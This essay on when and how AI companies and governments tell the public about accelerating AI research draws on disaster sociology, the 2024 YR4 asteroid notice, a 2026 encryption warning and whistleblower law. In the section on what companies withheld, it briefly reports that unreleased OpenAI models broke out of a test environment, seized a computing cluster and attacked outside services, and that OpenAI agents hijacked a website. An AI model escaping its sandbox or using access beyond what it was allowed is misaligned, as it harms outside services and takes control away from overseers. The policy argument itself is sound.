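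The loss curves reveal less about who is ahead than they seem to. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A rival can see that OpenAI's progress has sped up but can't calculate the gap between the two companies, which matters so much in the race models. To enforce a common limit, somebody would have to test every company's models on the same data, and publishing those results would reveal the gap. An independent auditor could avoid this by keeping the scores confidential and announcing only whether each company was within the limit.

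## What should the public be told, and how soon?

The public should hear within days, or a few weeks at most, that a warning exists, roughly how much AI research has sped up, and how uncertain that estimate is. Companies can keep their research methods and raw data confidential for much longer. A short delay makes sense when someone needs time to fix a particular weakness, such as poor security around a company's models, but fear of mass panic is a much weaker reason to wait.

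### Why the public has a claim to know

An intelligence explosion could take away people's jobs, their political power or their lives, and almost none of them will have any part in deciding whether to start one. It isn't possible to get individual consent from eight billion people, but people can vote, protest or sue if they know that AI progress is accelerating.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write *AI 2027*, expects companies to keep their most important advances to themselves (*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, 2025). He guesses that the public usually hears about a new AI capability three to nine months after it first exists. Once AI automates their research, he expects company leaders to try to lengthen this delay because they will worry about a public backlash, competitors and being shut down.

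A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the new systems were safe, and an even smaller group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo also explains why a company with bad intentions would still tell the president. If an employee revealed the project to a president who knew nothing about it, the president might shut it down, whereas a president who already knew the secret would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

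More readers would also find more mistakes. If each reviewer had a 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw in a company's safety argument, ten independent reviewers would catch it about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), and 100 would catch it more than 99% of the time. Real reviewers share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller, but outside review has already been useful, as when METR and Toby Ord examined OpenAI's perplexity scores.

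A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubts that publicity would give ordinary people real influence. Nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of a whole population, the commenter argues, so a government that heard the news would take control of the project or subvert any attempt at a public decision. Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. But publicity would force that group to answer critics, and courts and legislators can only intervene in something they know about.

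### What companies could publish

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) assessed their request in an August report. It was unsure how much automation would speed up AI progress, but still recommended that companies publish five kinds of information:

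- how capable AI models are in general, and what is driving their progress
- how well they do the tasks that make up AI research
- how each company uses them in its own research, including staffing, computing power and how often people check the work
- how the company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong
- the document that describes how its models should behave.

IFP thinks the sensitivity of this information is manageable, because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry-wide technical figures, and the public interest in knowing about a company's automation outweighs the company's commercial concerns. It makes exceptions for breakthroughs that foreign companies can't match and for some particularly sensitive items that only the government should see.

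However, IFP wants the law to require publication only of information about managing risks, incidents and model behaviour. Companies could still withhold how fast they are progressing and how much they use AI in research, which are the figures that matter most in an acceleration warning.

Kokotajlo would give companies less choice. A company would have to publish its best internal results once its models reached an agreed score on certain tests. It would also have to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally, publish its argument that the models were safe, and let employees criticise that argument without getting approval. With so many people given access, it would be hard to keep spies out. The automatic trigger is a better idea, because executives who have reasons to wait would not control the timing.

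### Theft, racing and misreading

Thieves who hear of an acceleration learn whose model weights are worth stealing. Kokotajlo replies that China's government will probably find out anyway, as Stalin did about the atomic bomb while most of Congress knew nothing. That may be true of China, but criminals and smaller countries don't have China's spies. A company that knows its security is poor should fix the worst problems before it announces anything. It should set a deadline for the repairs so that they don't become an excuse for staying silent.

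The second objection is that publicity makes rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He may be wrong about a government that hasn't yet decided to spend heavily, and in the race models, news of a narrow lead can be dangerous. A rival learns most from methods and exact comparisons, so a company can reduce this risk by publishing its own rate of progress without ranking itself against others.

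People can also misread a summary. Dawn (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, reported Anthropic's statement in June that AI's ability to complete tasks on its own was doubling roughly every four months. IFP gives a doubling time of roughly seven months for software engineering. Over a year, the first rate means an eightfold increase (2^(12/4)) and the second about a 3.3-fold increase (2^(12/7)). Both could reasonably describe different tasks or periods, but people who saw only the first figure would get a very different idea of the danger from those who saw only the second.

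It helps to publish a range, explain what the figure doesn't measure and let independent experts discuss it. For example, IFP notes that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. Readers who know of this disagreement are less likely to treat either result as settled.

### Would people panic?

Sociologists have looked for mass panic since the 1950s and have found little of it. Enrico Quarantelli, who later helped found the Disaster Research Center, defined panic in a 1954 article as acute fear in which people lose self-control and flee without regard for others. He thought people panic only when they believe they may soon be trapped and feel powerless and alone.

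In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of research and concluded that people in disasters rarely lose control and are more likely to help others, often strangers. When a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people in 1977, many of the staff led out the guests they had been serving.

Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials can fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, and that their own panic can do more damage because they control so many resources. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters, while officials were repeating stories of violence that turned out to be greatly exaggerated. In June 2026, the US government had Anthropic's new models taken offline about a day after a phone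 call. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it was more abrupt than any public reaction to an announcement about AI.

The finding that panic is rare doesn't rule out other harmful reactions, because Quarantelli's narrow definition of panic excludes people who calmly do something that hurts everyone. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. This advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. They had heard days of conflicting statements from the company and the authorities, and leaving was a reasonable response to the uncertainty.

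A bad reaction to an acceleration warning would probably most resemble a bank run. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost money on bonds and needed new capital, and the next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Each had good reason to hurry, because those who waited risked getting their money last. Investors who heard that AI was about to transform the economy might rush to sell shares in the same way.

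Secrecy wouldn't prevent this, because insiders could still sell first. A company can reduce the harm by releasing the full summary to everyone at once after markets close, and by telling people what it and the government will do next. Describing those next steps also helps with Quarantelli's second condition, since people feel less powerless when there is a plan.

### The asteroid that might have hit Earth

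In early 2025 astronomers told the public about an asteroid that they were still almost sure would miss Earth. A telescope in Chile had found the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on December 27, 2024. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032.

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, already had a rule to issue a notice about any object larger than about 10 metres whose chance of hitting Earth exceeds 1%. The asteroid passed that level on January 27, and the network published its notice two days later. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18, the highest it had recorded for an object of the asteroid's size or larger, and fell to 0.004% by February 24.

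Astronomers had explained in advance that the chance of a collision might rise before it fell. Early observations leave a wide range of possible paths. If Earth takes up one-hundredth of that range, the chance of a collision is about 1%. When new observations halve the range, the chance rises to about 2% if Earth is still inside it, or falls to almost nothing if Earth is outside.

Newspapers covered the asteroid heavily and people made jokes about it, but there was no sign of mass flight or hoarding. The publicity didn't hinder the science either, and astronomers soon pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at the asteroid to measure its size.

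The rule is the easiest part to copy. It meant that nobody had to decide during a crisis whether the public could cope with the news. AI companies and governments could agree in advance that a particular measurement, such as an outside auditor's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled, triggers a public notice within a set number of days.

Other parts of the asteroid comparison apply less well to AI. Astronomers share their observations, so several teams can calculate an orbit independently, whereas most evidence of AI acceleration belongs to the company it describes. Public discussion could also speed up AI progress, but it doesn't affect an asteroid. And in 2025 the public had almost eight years before the possible impact, far longer than an intelligence explosion might allow.

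A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If the estimates are accurate, about 99 in 100 asteroids that only just pass the 1% level will miss. People may start ignoring warnings as a result. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. For AI, it may be better to publish the figures every month, whatever they are, and use the word "warning" only for a large change that an outsider has checked.

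### What companies published and withheld in 2026

No such rule existed in 2026, so AI companies decided for themselves what to publish. Anthropic was the most open about acceleration. Its June essay, *When AI builds itself*, warned that AI might be able to build its own successors before most institutions were prepared. According to Dawn, the company asked the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause that others could verify. It argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was ahead. In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research Claude was doing, and METR's redacted assessment followed.

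OpenAI's main evidence was the perplexity scores it published in November, which didn't show how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research.

Companies had commercial reasons to publish some of this. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before publishing its June essay. A claim that AI is speeding up a company's research is a warning, but investors can also read it as a sign that the company is doing well. That doesn't make the claim false, but a company's willingness to publish acceleration figures is poor evidence that it would publish something embarrassing.

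A better test is the case of the German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in May. Company officials knew about the hijacking for weeks before Reuters revealed it in September. They may have wanted to finish investigating, but other developers could have used the information to check their own agents, and the website's users had an even clearer interest in knowing.

In July, according to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. IFP concludes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that month, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but to the government, so someone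 would still have to tell the public.

### The encryption warning

A warning about encryption, the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and much of the internet, is the clearest recent example of telling different audiences different amounts. In December 2026 American officials urged organisations to replace some of their encryption faster, but wouldn't describe the discoveries that had prompted the advice.

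The secret discoveries concern older encryption, and the companies that made them have since confirmed that they are unrelated to the lattice papers Anthropic published on November 30. Those papers described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies the new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic had shown the research to outside cryptographers and the US government before publication, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), and the outsiders judged that it didn't threaten encryption now in use.

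*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared that China might steal the results. It isn't clear whether all of them did.

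| Audience | When | What it heard |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence and testing officials | From the summer | The companies' progress, directly from the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | By December 3, through classified channels | A new and valid discovery affects encryption in use |
| Operators of US classified and military networks | December 2 | Replace older encryption immediately, starting with a list of unapproved methods |
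| British banks | December 2 | Move to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible |
| Public | December 2 | AI companies have found something that affects some encryption, but there is no immediate and widespread threat |
| Public | December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses, which are mathematical and don't affect the new standards |

The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director's office issued the public statement of December 2, which named no affected algorithm. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster change the same day, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The Bank of England's message to lenders became public two days after the bank sent it, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography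 Fast* (2026).

Telling officials first had benefits. It let the agencies prepare instructions that people could follow without knowing the secret, and it gave the companies time to restrict access to their findings and strengthen their safeguards. The information also stayed secret for months.

But at least ten weeks passed between the end of summer and the public warning. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they have the means. People who sent sensitive information during those weeks had no chance to take extra precautions. Americans also voted in the November midterm elections without knowing about the discoveries or the government's request to stop the research. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". But he considers the handling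 of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

### A confusing week

The public warning went badly at first. On the same day, officials told operators of sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" replacing their encryption and told everyone else that there was no immediate threat. Both messages made sense, because replacing encryption takes years and has to start early. But people saw them together, two days after an unrelated paper from Anthropic, and many couldn't tell how worried to be. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

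British officials cleared up part of the confusion before American officials did. On December 3, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts and that those with automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything. He wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

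Some of the people best able to explain the danger couldn't discuss it publicly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Late on December 3, NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, published a short statement that named no algorithms, and didn't link to it from its home page.

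Others guessed which encryption methods were affected. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said the company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two most common kinds of older web encryption were. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that the problem might lie in a widely used family called elliptic curves. A foreign intelligence service could make the same inference, so withholding the name of the affected method may have hidden more from ordinary users than from attackers.

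*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. A US official said that nobody needed to hoard food. People worried, and some sold, but the reports describe speculation and trading rather than mass panic.

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement, after consulting the government on "what to disclose and when". They confirmed that they had found the weaknesses and promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027. They wouldn't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

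OpenAI and Anthropic could have published nearly all of this on December 2 without helping an attacker. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that the companies and the government still haven't explained whether the discoveries break any encryption or only weaken the assumptions behind it. With even a rough answer, people would have known how urgent the problem was.

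An acceleration warning would be safer to explain in public than a warning about weak encryption, because a figure such as "three times as fast" doesn't help anyone attack a bank. But it would also be harder to explain. Officials could tell people to install better encryption without saying why, because it already existed. They have no similar fix to recommend for a speed-up in AI research, so they would have to explain the danger itself. It would help to write that explanation before the first private briefing and to leave several independent experts free to answer questions about it.

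### When employees go public

If a company and the government both stay silent, the public may depend on an employee for a warning. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Some signed anonymously. Weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

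The letter set out whom employees should warn first. Companies would create an anonymous way for them to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Employees would use this process first if it was adequate, but could tell the public if it failed or didn't exist. Companies would promise not to punish them for then revealing confidential information about risks, provided they tried not to reveal more than necessary.

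This is a sensible order for most safety complaints, but it could be slow for warnings about acceleration. An employee can't easily tell when a process has failed if the board keeps asking for another month. A company could solve this by setting a deadline, after which silence counts as failure. The letter's list also leaves out legislators, who could question the company without publishing its secrets.

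American law still gives employees much less freedom than the signatories wanted. They noted that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. Speeding up AI research isn't a crime. Several laws might help in particular cases:

- California's SB 53 covers some reports of catastrophic danger, but not reports to journalists.
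- The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. It could matter more once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, if a company misleads investors about its research.
- The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation. Telling a newspaper doesn't qualify.

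The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to reports of dangers to public safety, public health or national security, but it was still a bill when IFP reviewed it in August 2026. The First Amendment gives little protection against a private employer because it restrains the government.

An employee who speaks to a journalist about a lawful acceleration could therefore lose their job and face a lawsuit. The safest approach is to see an independent lawyer first, then tell a regulator and a member of Congress, leaving out anything classified. If that has no effect and the danger is growing, the employee can tell the public that a warning exists, when the company learned of it and who else knows. Journalists and legislators can then demand the figures from the company, so the employee doesn't have to take any documents home.
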